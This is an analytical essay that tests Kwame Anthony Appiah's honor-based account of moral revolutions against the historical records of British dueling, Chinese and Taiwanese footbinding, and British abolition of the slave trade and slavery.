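Andrew's explanation is almost the reverse of Simpson's. In her view, the commercial middle class helped to end dueling by opposing it. Its members condemned the duel as an upper-class vice and put forward their own "redefinition" of a gentleman (quoted in Banks). James Kelly reached a similar conclusion about Ireland, where he saw the end of dueling as a victory for the rule of law over aristocratic privilege. In *Analysing honour*, a Marxist review of Appiah's book, Harvey (2011) goes further and says that moral revolutions happened because social revolutions were happening at the same time.

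Andrew's account gives the old arguments a larger role than Appiah's does. If middle-class Britons already accepted the religious and legal case against dueling, that case would matter more as they gained votes and bought more newspapers. A member of Parliament who could ignore a Methodist shopkeeper's opinion of dueling in 1820 might have needed that shopkeeper's vote in 1840, even if the man's reasons had not changed.

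Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, offer an economic explanation that needs no moral argument. A small ruling class ran the government largely on personal trust. Its members needed to know who had invested in the relationships and reputation that made a man trustworthy, but they could not observe this directly. Allen and Reed argue that the duel worked as a screen. If each duelist had a one in fifteen chance of dying, a man whose career depended on his standing among the ruling families might accept that risk to keep it, while a man with little standing to lose would decline. Fighting therefore showed that a man had a lot to lose by cheating his friends.

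This would explain why men fought over trivial insults, since a trivial quarrel tests a man just as well as a serious one. It would also explain the strict rules and the exclusion of people outside the elite. If Allen and Reed are right, we should expect dueling to fade once governments stop relying on personal trust to fill offices. But their theory doesn't easily explain the most famous British duel, because one of the duelists was the Duke of Wellington, and after Waterloo nobody needed to test whether he belonged to the ruling class.

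### The 1843 killing and the new Articles of War

In 1843 a Lieutenant Munro shot and killed his brother-in-law, Colonel Fawcett, in a duel. Munro fled, and a jury acquitted the seconds. The next year support for new laws against dueling reached its height, but the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, refused to debate a bill, arguing that the courts would follow public opinion anyway. According to Masterson, the only direct change was to the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code. The new Articles punished dueling and told officers that honorable men apologize for insults and accept apologies.

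Juries remained lenient. In 1846 a jury acquitted the survivor of a fatal duel at Gosport without leaving the courtroom. Munro returned in 1847 and a jury convicted him of murder, but it asked for mercy and he served twelve months. Fear of hanging therefore cannot explain why duels stopped. The Articles are a more plausible cause, because many duelists were officers and an officer could lose his commission. They also support Appiah to some extent, since the army was trying to change what honor required as well as threatening punishment.

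But officers did not simply adopt the new code. In 1862 the army court-martialed Captain Arthur Robertson for failing to defend his reputation after another man called him a blackguard and threatened to horsewhip him. His fellow officers had tried to drive him out of the regiment for not fighting. The court acquitted him. During the trial, the judge advocate general had admitted that the Articles did not make clear what an insulted officer should do.

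### Davis's objection

Writing in The New York Review of Books, David Brion Davis accepts that changes in social class helped end dueling. But he does not see why moral argument should be considered irrelevant, and he is not convinced that a new honor code was central and lasting. He argues that the old moral objections gained force as society changed, which fits Andrew's history well. His argument weakens Appiah's inference from timing, because a centuries-old objection can still be new to the people in power.

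He points out that Appiah doesn't trace where the new code came from or whether it lasted. Some critics thought in 1829 that Wellington should have met the insult with contempt, which suggests a new idea of how a gentleman should behave. Appiah also doesn't say how ordinary people dealt with insults. In London, Shoemaker notes, lower-class men often settled such disputes by boxing, which gentlemen had come to think vulgar by the end of the eighteenth century.

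Masterson's research makes this gap look more serious, because she finds that nothing meaningful replaced the duel. In 1844 reformers proposed "courts of honor" where gentlemen could have settled disputes without fighting, but none of the schemes succeeded. During the Robertson trial the *Morning Post* complained, in effect, that dueling should have continued until something "could have replaced" it, and other newspapers were openly nostalgic. Yet duels did not come back. The last documented duel between two Englishmen in England was between rival candidates in the 1852 election.

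Appiah can answer that his theory requires only that fighting stopped earning respect, not that gentlemen had finished working out a new code. They could agree that fighting no longer earned respect while disagreeing about what to do instead. The publisher's description of Banks's book on the English duel, *A Polite Exchange of Bullets*, on Better Read's page gives him some support, because it credits conflicts of ideas within honor culture with hastening the end of dueling. If that is right, some of the arguments that mattered may have been about what deserved respect, as the pamphleteer's was in 1728 when he called duelists cowards.

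### Britain compared with the Continent

Britain's history refutes the general claim that a sound argument soon ends a practice once it is widely known and supported by church and law. Dueling survived such an argument for two hundred years. Winchilsea's letter to Falmouth shows how honor could make a man fight even when he believed he was in the wrong. But we can't tell from Britain's history alone how much each cause contributed to the end of dueling, because so many things changed together between 1829 and 1852. The middle class gained votes, newspapers reached more readers, the army rewrote its rules and gentlemen became less tolerant of violence.

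In France and Germany, the middle class took up dueling in the nineteenth century, and the practice survived into the twentieth. So a custom does not always become vulgar when it spreads down the social scale. Appiah's mechanism must depend on some further condition that held in Britain but not in France or Germany, such as an elite that cared more about keeping newcomers out.

Ridicule did not always work either. Mark Twain joked in 1880 that the French duel was dangerous mainly because it took place outdoors, where the duelists might catch cold. *Killing with Courtesy* reports that one contemporary counted 3,918 duels in Italy between 1879 and 1899, and only twenty deaths. Twain's mockery is a poor test of Appiah's theory, since French duelists had little reason to care what an American humorist thought of them. A better test would be whether Frenchmen whose respect they wanted also mocked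 the duel.

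## The end of footbinding in China and Taiwan

Footbinding usually began when a girl was between five and eight. Her mother or another woman bent the four smaller toes under the sole, forced the sole toward the heel and wrapped the foot tightly in cloth. The girl wore the bindings day and night for years. In the most extreme form, her arch broke, and she grew up with a foot about four inches long that could never recover. In a milder form, only the toes broke, so she could later remove the cloth and, after a painful transition, walk much as other women did. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analyzed surveys of elderly women in rural China, in which nearly a quarter of those with bound feet recalled an infection, a figure that excludes girls who died of one.

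Footbinding probably started at the imperial court around the tenth century and spread downward. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) cites an old account in which people copied a palace dancer until they were ashamed not to. By 1835, between half and four-fifths of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the district. Most of those who didn't came from the poorest families, who needed women to work in the fields, so natural feet looked low-class. Honor helped keep footbinding going long before reformers appealed to honor to end it.

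The missionary Justus Doolittle reported in 1865 that many poor families bound their daughters' feet in the hope of marrying them into a more comfortable life. Some Chinese told him that binding was useless but that they had to conform for the sake of a proper marriage. These people already accepted an argument against footbinding but still followed the custom.

### Early bans and later edicts

The Manchus, who replaced the Ming dynasty in 1644, did not bind their daughters' feet and disapproved of the custom. Mackie writes that they tried to abolish it in 1665 with intimidating penalties and failed entirely, and that another edict failed in 1847. *How moral progress happens* (rosehadshar, 2022) describes weaker efforts: a proposal in 1664 that the court withdrew, and a condemnation in 1838 that nobody enforced. The difference matters because the failure of an unenforced ban is weak evidence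 about what law can do.

Accounts of the later measures conflict too. The emperor seems to have banned footbinding in 1898, but only briefly. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips say the government reinstated the ban in 1905, while rosehadshar and David Brion Davis put the next edict in 1902. Davis says it urged people to stop. He dates Sun Yat-sen's national ban to 1911, but Mackie's date of 1912 is more likely, since the republic began that year.

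### Kang Youwei and China's reputation

Japan's defeat of China in 1895 humiliated the literati, the scholars who governed the country after passing competitive examinations. Many of them concluded that China had to modernize and could learn from the West. Christian missionaries made the case against footbinding to these scholars in newspapers and magazines.

In his 1898 memorandum, Kang Youwei asked the emperor to ban footbinding. He warned that mothers with bound feet had weak children, which put China at a disadvantage in competing with other nations. He wrote, "There is nothing which makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding." Other reformers pointed out that nobody bound feet in the time of Confucius, so a patriot could abandon the custom without feeling that he was giving in to foreigners.

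Appiah argues that collective honor led the literati to turn against footbinding, and that the change then spread beyond them. Lower-status families had copied the practice from higher-status families, so it lost much of its appeal when those families stopped.

If Davis is right in The New York Review of Books that Kang's arguments were new, China doesn't fit Appiah's argument from timing very well, because Kang's arguments appeared shortly before the change. Appiah could still be right that there were no new moral arguments, since Kang was writing partly about national strength. But then new arguments of another kind succeeded where the old moral ones had failed, so the Chinese case doesn't show that argument did little.

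Some of the new arguments were bad. Kang's ally Liang Qichao popularized an image of women with bound feet as parasites, though many of them worked hard. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips estimate that a Chinese girl who spun cotton for sale made about 139 grams of thread a day. In some counties girls made more than the 217 grams a day that enslaved girls averaged with similar tools on Thomas Jefferson's plantations. Yet some women came to accept the reformers' view of them, and one told interviewers that she "spun, didn't work, didn't walk."

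The campaign that reached China's elite used both true and false claims, and we have no evidence that the true ones persuaded better. Training by debate is dangerous if true claims are no more persuasive than false ones.

### Footbinding as a convention

Mackie argues that people who disliked footbinding kept doing it because it was a convention, and no family could stop alone without ruining its daughter's chances of marriage.

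Suppose two families, the Zhaos and the Lins, each have a son and a daughter, and each hopes to marry its children to the other's. Marriage adds 10 to each family's welfare, and binding a daughter's feet subtracts 4 through pain, illness and lost work. Each family accepts only a bride raised as it raises its own daughter, so if one family binds and the other doesn't, nobody marries.

| | The Lins bind | The Lins do not bind |
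|---|---|---|
| The Zhaos bind | Zhaos 6, Lins 6 | Zhaos −4, Lins 0 |
| The Zhaos do not bind | Zhaos 0, Lins −4 | Zhaos 10, Lins 10 |

Both families do best if neither binds. But if the Zhaos expect the Lins to bind, they get 6 by binding and 0 by refusing, so they bind. The Lins reason the same way.

Now suppose a pamphlet convinces both families that binding does more harm than they thought, and they now put the harm at 7 instead of 4. If both bind, each gets 3, which is still better than the 0 a family would get by stopping alone. Both therefore keep binding, even though the argument convinced them. An argument could make one family stop by itself only if it raised the harm above 10, the whole value of the marriage.

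A mother in this position who judged a debate could honestly rule that China would be better off without footbinding and also that she should bind her own daughter's feet. Whether she ruled for or against footbinding would depend on which of these questions the debaters argued.

The families need a way to change together. The antifootbinding societies provided one, a pledge in which members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about daughters would have been reckless without the promise about sons, which guaranteed that unbound girls would have men to marry. If the Zhaos and the Lins both take the pledge and trust each other, each family goes from 6 to 10.

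Mackie compares the choice facing many families to that of an audience in which everybody is standing. Anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. If all the people in a column of seats agree to sit, they have a poor view but are more comfortable, which may be worth it. Similarly, a fairly small group of families could gain from the pledge even though it left their children fewer people to marry. If the group grew large enough, families outside it would also do better to stop, and footbinding would end throughout the marriage market.

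Arguments still matter in Mackie's account. When people come to think worse of binding and better of natural feet, fewer families are needed to make a pledge worthwhile, and fewer to tip the marriage market away from binding. Mackie also thinks that learning that the rest of the world did not bind feet helped, because people who have seen only one custom may not realize they have a choice. In the version of his model that he applies to China, reform needed both the pledges and the education campaign.

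Missionaries founded the first anti-footbinding society in 1874 for their converts and borrowed the idea of a pledge from the American campaign against alcohol. According to rosehadshar, Chinese reformers set up societies in 1883 and 1895 that collapsed under local opposition. In 1895 Western women in Shanghai organized the Natural Foot Society, aimed at the non-Christian elite. A Chinese society followed in 1897 and eventually had 300,000 members.

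That was a large membership for a campaign but tiny for China, which had about 450 million people in 1900. Even if every member spoke for a household of five, the society covered about one person in 300. Members could still have tipped particular towns, since people mostly married locally. But the anthropologist Hill Gates told Mackie that the women she surveyed almost never recalled hearing any propaganda against footbinding. Mackie answered that the societies could have influenced villagers indirectly, through the example of the elite. This is possible, but it makes the pledges much harder to test as an explanation for the countryside. (Researchers have tested the convention account more directly on female genital cutting.)

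### How quickly binding stopped

A convention should collapse quickly once enough families in one place abandon it. Mackie's main evidence is Tinghsien, a conservative rural county 125 miles south of Beijing. He writes that the bound share of its population fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919, citing a 1943 article by Sidney Gamble. Davis repeats these figures.

The figures make sense as shares of women by year of birth. They cannot be shares of all women living in each calendar year, because a woman of twenty in 1899 was only forty in 1919, and if her arch had broken, she still had bound feet. Counted by year of birth, nearly all women born by 1889 had bound feet, as did most of those born in the 1890s, but none of those born in 1919 did. Binding began at about six to eight, so a girl born in 1899 reached that age around 1906, and a girl born in 1919 around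 1926. The custom therefore collapsed in Tinghsien over roughly those twenty years. That is still fast for a practice many centuries old, but it means most of the change came after Kang's memorandum and the first edicts, in the same years that factory cloth and a new republic arrived.

Taiwan has better records because Japan, which ruled the island from 1895, took censuses. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) reports that the share of women with bound feet fell from about 68 percent in 1905 to 11 percent in 1920. Its introduction gives these as shares of all adult women, but its detailed figures are for the Hoklo, the descendants of settlers from Fujian, who made up about four-fifths of the population. The Hakka, the next largest group, hardly ever bound feet.

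Footbinding declined in Taiwan as parents stopped binding girls' feet and women with bound feet took off the cloth. Parents had begun to stop by 1905, when between 75 and 80 percent of women over about 26 had bound feet, compared with 54.6 percent of girls aged 11 to 15. Those girls had reached the usual age for binding after the Japanese arrived. The colonial government had not yet banned footbinding, but it had run a health campaign in newspapers, sent speakers to schools and sponsored societies led by local doctors, scholars and businessmen. Cheng and colleagues credit this campaign with the decline among girls. Japanese rule changed other things too, but this is some of the best evidence that persuasion reduced footbinding.

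Grown women were slower to respond. Unbinding was painful and restored only part of their mobility. Of those who had ever had bound feet, fewer than 1 percent had unbound them by 1905, but 63 percent had by 1915. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this increase to sugarcane. Farmers planted far more of it in those years, and a plot of cane took about 79 days of women's work a year, compared with 16 days for the same area of rice.

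Townships where cane spread faster had more unbinding. But conservative farmers might have avoided both new crops and new customs, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, Cheng and colleagues used the railroads that sugar companies built only to carry cane. These lines encouraged farmers to plant cane but brought no passengers or other goods that might have changed local customs directly. They estimate that a large increase in cane, about 11 percentage points of a township's farmland, raised the share of women who unbound their feet by about 19 percentage points.

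This is good evidence that women's work mattered, but in the average township, cane's share of farmland rose only from about 5 to 11 percent between 1905 and 1912. At the estimated rate, that increase would account for about 11 percentage points of unbinding, while some 60 percent of women unbound. Most of the change needs another explanation, unless the women who unbound to cut cane inspired many others to do the same.

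Cheng and colleagues doubt that the campaigns caused the later unbinding, since they had persuaded few women to unbind before 1905. This is Appiah's argument from timing applied to campaigns, and it has the same weakness, because an old message can work better once a few neighbors have acted on it. Law may have contributed too. In 1915, the year of the later census, the government outlawed binding girls' feet but allowed adults to stay bound. Without counts for the years between, these data can't show how many women unbound in response to the ban.

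### Did bound feet lead to better marriages?

On the convention account, parents had reason to fear for an unbound daughter's marriage prospects. Brown, Bossen, Gates and colleagues (2012), in *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China*, tested this by interviewing more than 7,000 elderly village women. More than a third of those who explained the custom linked it to marriage, and many repeated sayings such as "no footbinding, no marriage." Yet 99 percent of all the women had married, and only 66 percent of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet.

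By then the custom was dying out in many places, so Brown and colleagues also looked separately at age groups in which at least half the women had once had bound feet. They compared the property of each woman's parents with that of her husband's family, counting land, a house and a draft animal. About 31 percent of the women had married into a richer household and 22 percent into a poorer one. Sichuan was the only place where women with bound feet clearly married up more often.

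Brown and colleagues conclude that bound feet did not generally bring better marriages. But Sichuan was also where they had by far the most data. Some comparisons included about 1,000 women with bound feet there, about 100 in the north, 45 in the southwest and fewer than ten in central China. The samples outside Sichuan were so small that a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected.

Evidence from Taiwan also suggests that bound feet helped women in the marriage market. Cheng and colleagues cite figures from John Shepherd showing that Hoklo women whose feet were never bound married at 20.4 on average, nearly two years later than women whose feet had been bound. Hakka men did not look for brides with bound feet, and some of them married Hoklo women. Where the Hakka were less than 1 percent of the population, 77.5 percent of Hoklo women had bound feet, compared with 34.6 percent where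 the Hakka were over 40 percent. Hoklo parents may have been responding to the local supply of husbands, as the convention account predicts. They may also have seen that their Hakka neighbors managed well with natural feet. Cheng and colleagues favor the marriage explanation, but their statistical test could not clearly separate the two.

A harder problem for Mackie is that, even after footbinding had begun to decline, many mothers warned daughters who took off their bindings that they would probably never marry. One mother in Sichuan kept rebinding her daughter's feet for nine years, against the father's wishes, and gave up only because the girl was so stubborn. If these mothers' expectations about marriage hadn't changed, a change in expectations can't have ended the custom in their families.

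### Girls' handwork

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates describe an eighty-year-old woman they call Lovely Flower. She remembered her mother binding her feet in a buckwheat field when she was seven. Her mother said that nobody would want her with big feet, then made her walk home, sit down and spin thread. Some of the thread was for neighbors, who paid in money or steamed bread.

Bossen and Gates think spinning explains footbinding better than the talk of marriage does. A girl who found walking painful would sit still and work, and her thread and cloth brought in income. When factory thread and cloth became cheap, her handwork lost its value and her mother had less reason to bind her feet. Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that new roads and railroads, rather than social pressure, ended the custom in rural areas.

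Bossen and Gates interviewed nearly 2,000 women and used an earlier survey of about 5,000 more. According to Jiao's review of their book, binding declined alongside the growth of textile factories or imports at every site they studied, including Ding county (Tinghsien), which historians know for its experiments in mass education. Girls who did handwork for income had 2.1 times the odds of having bound feet.

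But Bossen and Gates did not control for other differences between the girls, as rosehadshar points out. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips analyzed mostly the same surveys and controlled for factors such as family wealth, birth year and schooling. They found a weaker link. Girls who did paid handwork were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet across eleven provinces, and only 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan, where Bossen and Gates had put the figure at about 2.5.

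Suppose half the girls without paid handwork had bound feet. Even if factories wiped out all such work, that change alone would not bring binding anywhere near zero. On Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips's main estimate, binding among the girls who had done paid handwork would fall from 62 percent to 50. On Bossen and Gates's larger estimate, it would fall from 68 percent to 50.

The convention account could fill the gap, since a drop of that size might tip a village where many families were already unhappy with the custom. Mackie said as much when he read Gates's early results, which he thought complemented his theory. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) also combines marriage and work. Fan and Wu found that footbinding was more common where men had better chances of rising in society, which made families compete harder for husbands, and less common where families lost more by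 giving up a woman's labor. But nobody has shown that a loss of handwork tipped a particular village.

Binding may not have made girls more productive, either. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that girls with bound feet spun about as much per day as girls without. Mothers may have cared more about getting a seven-year-old to sit down at all than about her later output. But Jiao asks why they needed such an extreme method, and why some girls had their feet bound at four or fifteen, outside the usual age for starting handwork. She adds that Bossen and Gates never measured marriage alongside labor, so they can't say which mattered more.

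Shepherd's book *Footbinding as Fashion* offers contrary evidence from Hebei, the province that includes Tinghsien. The book draws on census data, missionary reports and surveys of farming and handicrafts. As rosehadshar summarizes it, Shepherd found no correlation in Hebei between the amount of commercial handwork and how common footbinding was. He regards binding as a status symbol and credits the campaign and the bans with ending it. rosehadshar thinks Shepherd's data are too coarse to undermine the handwork explanation. Coarse data could hide a weak link like the one Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found, but would be less likely to hide a strong one.

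### Cities and villages

Much of this disagreement arises because scholars who credit the moral campaign mostly study educated families in cities, while those who credit the economy mostly study villagers.

Honor best explains why footbinding declined in the cities. In the coastal cities, the decline came in the 1900s and 1910s, soon after the literati began to campaign against the practice. The first anti-footbinding societies appeared before China imported much yarn, and even in 1911 machines spun only about a quarter of the country's yarn. Probably few officials' families depended on what a seven-year-old earned by spinning. However, the evidence for the campaign comes largely from the societies' own records, and nobody surveyed urban parents about why they stopped binding their daughters' feet.

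Honor explains much less in the countryside. About 87 percent of the village women in Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips's data could not read, and the campaign relied on pamphlets and urban meetings. In Luliang, a county in Yunnan, more than 80 percent of girls born in the early 1940s still had their feet bound, more than forty years after Kang's warning about ridicule. Urban fashion may have reached other villages sooner, but national shame cannot have moved parents who did not know that foreigners ridiculed footbinding.

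Luliang is also strong evidence that the national ban was not enough to end footbinding, since the ban had been in force for three decades. About two-thirds of the women whom Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips asked had heard of a ban as girls, and they were no less likely than the others to have had bound feet. This test is imperfect because their mothers made the decision and might have known more or less about the law than they did. But interviews also suggest that the ban was not enough, because many families took off the bindings when inspectors came to collect fines and put them back on afterward. Law probably had more effect in Taiwan, where the government acted after years of campaigning and after footbinding had already declined greatly among girls.

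Changes in women's work are the best-supported cause of footbinding's decline in the villages, although the estimated effects are too small for work to be the whole explanation. In parts of Yunnan, families stopped binding girls' feet only in the 1950s, when the Communist government pushed women into collective labor. The convention account helps explain why so many people who disliked binding kept doing it and why the custom did not return. It is less useful for explaining what started the decline in any given village.

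rosehadshar concludes that the moral campaign probably sped up the end of footbinding in cities by years or even decades, but that economic change made its end close to inevitable. The judgment about cities is plausible. "Inevitable" is too strong, given how little of the decline the handwork figures can explain. The causes are also hard to separate, because pamphlets, officials, new fashions and factory yarn all reached the cities first and then traveled to the villages along the same roads and rivers.

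## The British abolition of the slave trade and slavery

The British campaign against slavery lasted fifty years and reached nearly every part of the country. By comparison, few people campaigned against dueling in any organized way, and the campaign against footbinding never reached most Chinese villagers. If moral argument has ever ended a practice, its effect should be easiest to see in the British case.

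Appiah thinks the arguments were old in this case too. The Daily Beast's review, *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, quotes his view that what changed was "the willingness to live by them." Whether he is right depends on who had heard the arguments and when.

### From the Quakers to the votes of 1792

A few Quakers protested against slavery in the late seventeenth century. But David Brion Davis points out in The New York Review of Books that Quakers in general went on owning and trading slaves until 1758–61, when they resolved to end the practice among themselves. In 1772 the judges in Somerset's case held that a master could not force a slave to leave Britain. According to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies (IALS, 2021), this gave slaves in Britain an important protection but did not free them.

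In 1787 a small group, most of them Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Thomas Clarkson traveled the country for it, and William Wilberforce became its spokesman in Parliament. The society campaigned against the trade but not against slavery itself. In 1788 it announced that even a gradual end to slavery "never formed any part of the plan of this society."

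Abolitionists in Manchester did much to turn this into a mass campaign. They opened a petition to all the city's inhabitants, advertised it in newspapers and wrote to the mayor of every principal town asking for more petitions (Jones 1998, *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*). The Manchester petition had 10,639 signatures, equal to more than a fifth of the city's population, according to Understanding Slavery's *Campaigning against Slavery*. In 1788 the House of Commons received about a hundred petitions against the trade. Planters, merchants and shipowners petitioned to keep it.

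Parliament began an inquiry and passed Dolben's Act, which limited how many people a slave ship could carry relative to its tonnage. Some abolitionists feared that regulating the trade would make it look acceptable. "Regulate murder as you please, it still remains murder," wrote James Ramsay, a clergyman who had lived in the Caribbean.

The inquiry also gave campaigners facts they could print. Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* describes how the Plymouth committee used parliamentary evidence about a Liverpool slave ship, the *Brookes*, to draw a diagram of Africans packed between its decks. London abolitionists soon reprinted it, and it became the best-known image of the trade.

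In 1791 the Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88. Campaigners then urged the public to give up sugar grown by slaves, and Clarkson thought as many as 300,000 people did so. Early the next year the Commons received 519 petitions with an estimated 390,000 signatures. Britain had about ten million people and women did not sign, so perhaps one man in six or seven signed.

On April 2, 1792, Wilberforce moved to abolish the trade at once. Henry Dundas, a senior minister, amended the motion to make abolition gradual, and the Commons passed the amended motion by 230 votes to 85. MPs later set 1796 as the date, but the House of Lords blocked the measure.

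### The long delay before 1807

British ships went on carrying slaves for another fifteen years. One reason was the revolt that enslaved people began in August 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. When the news reached Britain that autumn, Wilberforce postponed his motion, and some supporters again confused ending the trade with freeing the slaves. Clarkson replied that ending the trade was the best way to prevent revolts in British colonies. Many petitioners in 1792 took up this argument, which appealed to safety as well as justice.

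After war with revolutionary France began in 1793, opponents could associate abolition with French radicalism. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* suggests that this association damaged the campaign, and credits the eventual ban on the trade more to supporters in Parliament than to mass support. In 1806 Parliament stopped British merchants from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, a restriction that abolitionists could defend as a wartime measure against Britain's enemies. In 1807 it banned the whole British trade, after a Commons vote of 283 to 16.

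Public opinion soon became hard to ignore. In the Yorkshire election of 1807, two of Wilberforce's rivals came from families that owned slaves, and each side attacked the other for it. The 1814 peace treaty with France, which let the French continue their slave trade for five more years, drew 861 petitions in protest. Huzzey calls this campaign abolitionism "at its safest and most conservative," since even Caribbean slave-owners could support a ban on a foreign competitor's trade.

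### Emancipation and its price

The ban did not free anyone who was already enslaved. Abolitionists founded the Anti-Slavery Society in 1823 and at first asked only for better treatment and gradual emancipation. Plymouth's petitioners kept to these moderate demands through the 1820s, probably to attract as many signatures as possible. Meanwhile, more radical campaigners in the provinces were coming to favor immediate emancipation.

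The largest wave of petitions came in the winter of 1830–31, but it did not end slavery. In December 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica revolted, and 14 whites and 540 enslaved people died. White colonists then destroyed the chapels of the missionaries they blamed for the revolt, and several missionaries came to Britain to tell their congregations what had happened.

The revolt in Saint-Domingue had embarrassed British abolitionists, but the one in Jamaica helped them. The contrast may show how far British opinion had moved in forty years, because many people now blamed the slaveholders for the violence. But the two revolts also differed. The Jamaican rebels killed few people, and British churchgoers could identify with the persecuted missionaries.

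The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats in Parliament to Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and Sheffield, which had petitioned against the slave trade since 1788 but had no MPs of their own. At the next election, abolitionists asked candidates to pledge support for immediate emancipation. Jones reports an estimate that voters elected about 200 MPs who favored it. The group that defended Caribbean slave-owners fell by half, to about twenty.

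The Slavery Abolition Act received royal assent on August 28, 1833. Children under six were to be free when it took effect in August 1834. Everyone else became an "apprentice" who had to go on working for the same master. This system lasted until August 1838, when the colonial assemblies ended it under pressure from Britain.

*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* records that the Act's full title included a promise of "compensating the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves." The government first offered owners a loan of £15 million, but this became a grant of £20 million, about £25 for each of the 800,000 people being freed, who received nothing themselves. Quartz puts the sum at 40 percent of the government's budget. Researchers at University College London traced awards to 46,000 slave-owners, according to REF 2021, a national assessment of university research.

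Many provincial abolitionists opposed paying slave owners for people they had no right to own. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the cause in the Commons, was willing to agree to the payments to get the law passed. He reportedly exclaimed, "People's principles are the greatest nuisances in life," after a difficult meeting with 339 delegates from around the country.

### What the petition figures measure

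| Campaign | Main demand | Petitions | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | End or regulate the British slave trade | About 100 | No national total |
| 1792 | End the British slave trade | 519 | About 390,000 |
| 1814 | Stop the French slave trade | 861 | About 755,000 |
| 1830–31 | End colonial slavery | 5,484 | No national total |
| 1833 | End colonial slavery immediately | 5,020 | About 1.5 million |

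Parliamentary clerks seldom recorded the number of signatures on petitions before 1833, according to *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture* (Huzzey and Miller, 2020). The historian Seymour Drescher estimated the 1792 total from the records of only 44 petitions, and Jones thinks that estimate may be slightly too high.

Petitions against slavery rose tenfold between 1792 and 1830, but the number of opponents may have grown less, because Britons were petitioning far more about everything. The Commons received 144 public petitions in 1801 and 18,056 in 1841. Abolitionists had also begun asking each chapel congregation for its own petition, and many of these were short. Those from the Staffordshire pottery towns averaged only about 80 names in 1833. A Methodist could sign once with his chapel and again with his town, so 1.5 million signatures came from fewer than 1.5 million people.

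Even so, the table shows that the campaign of 1830–31 produced more petitions than the campaign of 1833. Both asked Parliament to end slavery, but only the later one succeeded. The moral case had hardly changed in two years and the honor code was the same, so by the reasoning Appiah applies to old arguments, neither can explain on its own why emancipation came in 1833. The revolt in Jamaica and the new House of Commons explain the timing much better.

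### Was slavery already unprofitable?

For more than a century, most British people regarded abolition as a triumph of virtue over self-interest. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued instead that American independence had started an irreversible decline in Britain's Caribbean colonies. Protective duties kept their sugar planters in business, but led to overproduction and raised prices for British consumers. Meanwhile Britain was moving toward free trade, which Williams thought incompatible with slavery. On this view, Parliament chose abolition because slavery was no longer profitable.

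From the 1970s, Roger Anstey, Drescher and David Eltis showed that the British slave system was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. Slave labor in the Americas reached its greatest economic importance only afterward. Drescher titled his book *Econocide* because he thought ending the trade amounted to economic suicide for an important part of the British economy. His later history, *Abolition* (2009), cites an estimate from 1814 that about 1.1 million people were enslaved in the British Empire. A third of them lived in Caribbean colonies that Britain had recently conquered, so planters had new land to develop and strong reasons to want more slaves.

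This evidence refutes the claim that Parliament abandoned a dying trade in 1807, but it is less decisive about emancipation in 1833. UCL's *Project Context* (2013) lists doubts among financiers and merchants about slavery's long-term profits as one cause of emancipation, along with slave resistance and the popular campaign. Some abolitionists also made an economic case. In the 1820s James Cropper, a Quaker merchant from Liverpool, attacked the duties that protected Caribbean sugar. The New Humanist reviewer complains that Appiah dismisses economic explanations too readily, and for 1833 this is a fair criticism.

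Davis points out that rejecting Williams's theory leaves a puzzle. The politicians who supported abolition also tolerated slavery in British India and long hours for women and children in British mills and mines. If arguments about cruelty persuaded them to abolish slavery against Britain's economic interests, it is strange that such arguments didn't persuade them to act in these other cases. Davis thinks historians have never fully explained this, and that Appiah's account of honor explains part of it.

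### Appiah's three roles for honor

Appiah finds honor at work in the reputation of the nation, in competition between cities and in the self-respect of workers.

National honor became an issue during the American Revolution. The British mocked Americans for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and Americans replied that Britain was the world's largest slave trader. Each side now had a reason to be embarrassed. Davis adds that Napoleon later helped the British cause by restoring slavery and the slave trade, because Britain could then claim moral superiority over its enemy.

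However, much of the evidence for national pride comes from after the ban. Jones writes that abolition changed from a contentious cause into a symbol of national virtue once the Act of 1807 passed, and both political parties tried to take credit for it. This pride helps explain the huge response to the French treaty in 1814, but it can't explain the vote of 1807. Before the vote, Wilberforce appealed to the nation's honor but also told his countrymen they needed humility.

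Appiah finds a second role for honor in the race between industrial cities to send the earliest or largest petition. In 1792 the London society regularly gave newspapers lists of the petitions received, partly to encourage places that had not yet acted. More than 13,000 people signed in Glasgow and more than 9,000 in Edinburgh. After York's city corporation petitioned alone in 1788, a clergyman at the Minster called for a petition from the inhabitants it had left out. Individuals could also win respect. Plymouth's leading men signed requests for antislavery meetings, and the mayor often had the requests printed with their names. Huzzey describes these requests as "conspicuous statements of virtue as well as opinion."

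Rivalry can explain why petitions multiplied so quickly, but not why cities competed to oppose slavery in particular. People gain respect by signing only if those around them already admire the cause. Religious networks could also explain the spread, since about a third of those who sent news of petitions to the London society in 1792 were Quakers.

Appiah gives most weight to the third role, the dignity of labor. People had looked down on manual work for centuries. As industry grew, British workers and their employers wanted it to be respected, but slavery linked it with degradation. Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion* reports Appiah's view that workers who were often racist still opposed plantation slavery because it offended their sense of dignity. A review in International Socialism notes that he borrows here from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel and treats abolition as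 part of the workers' own struggle for recognition.

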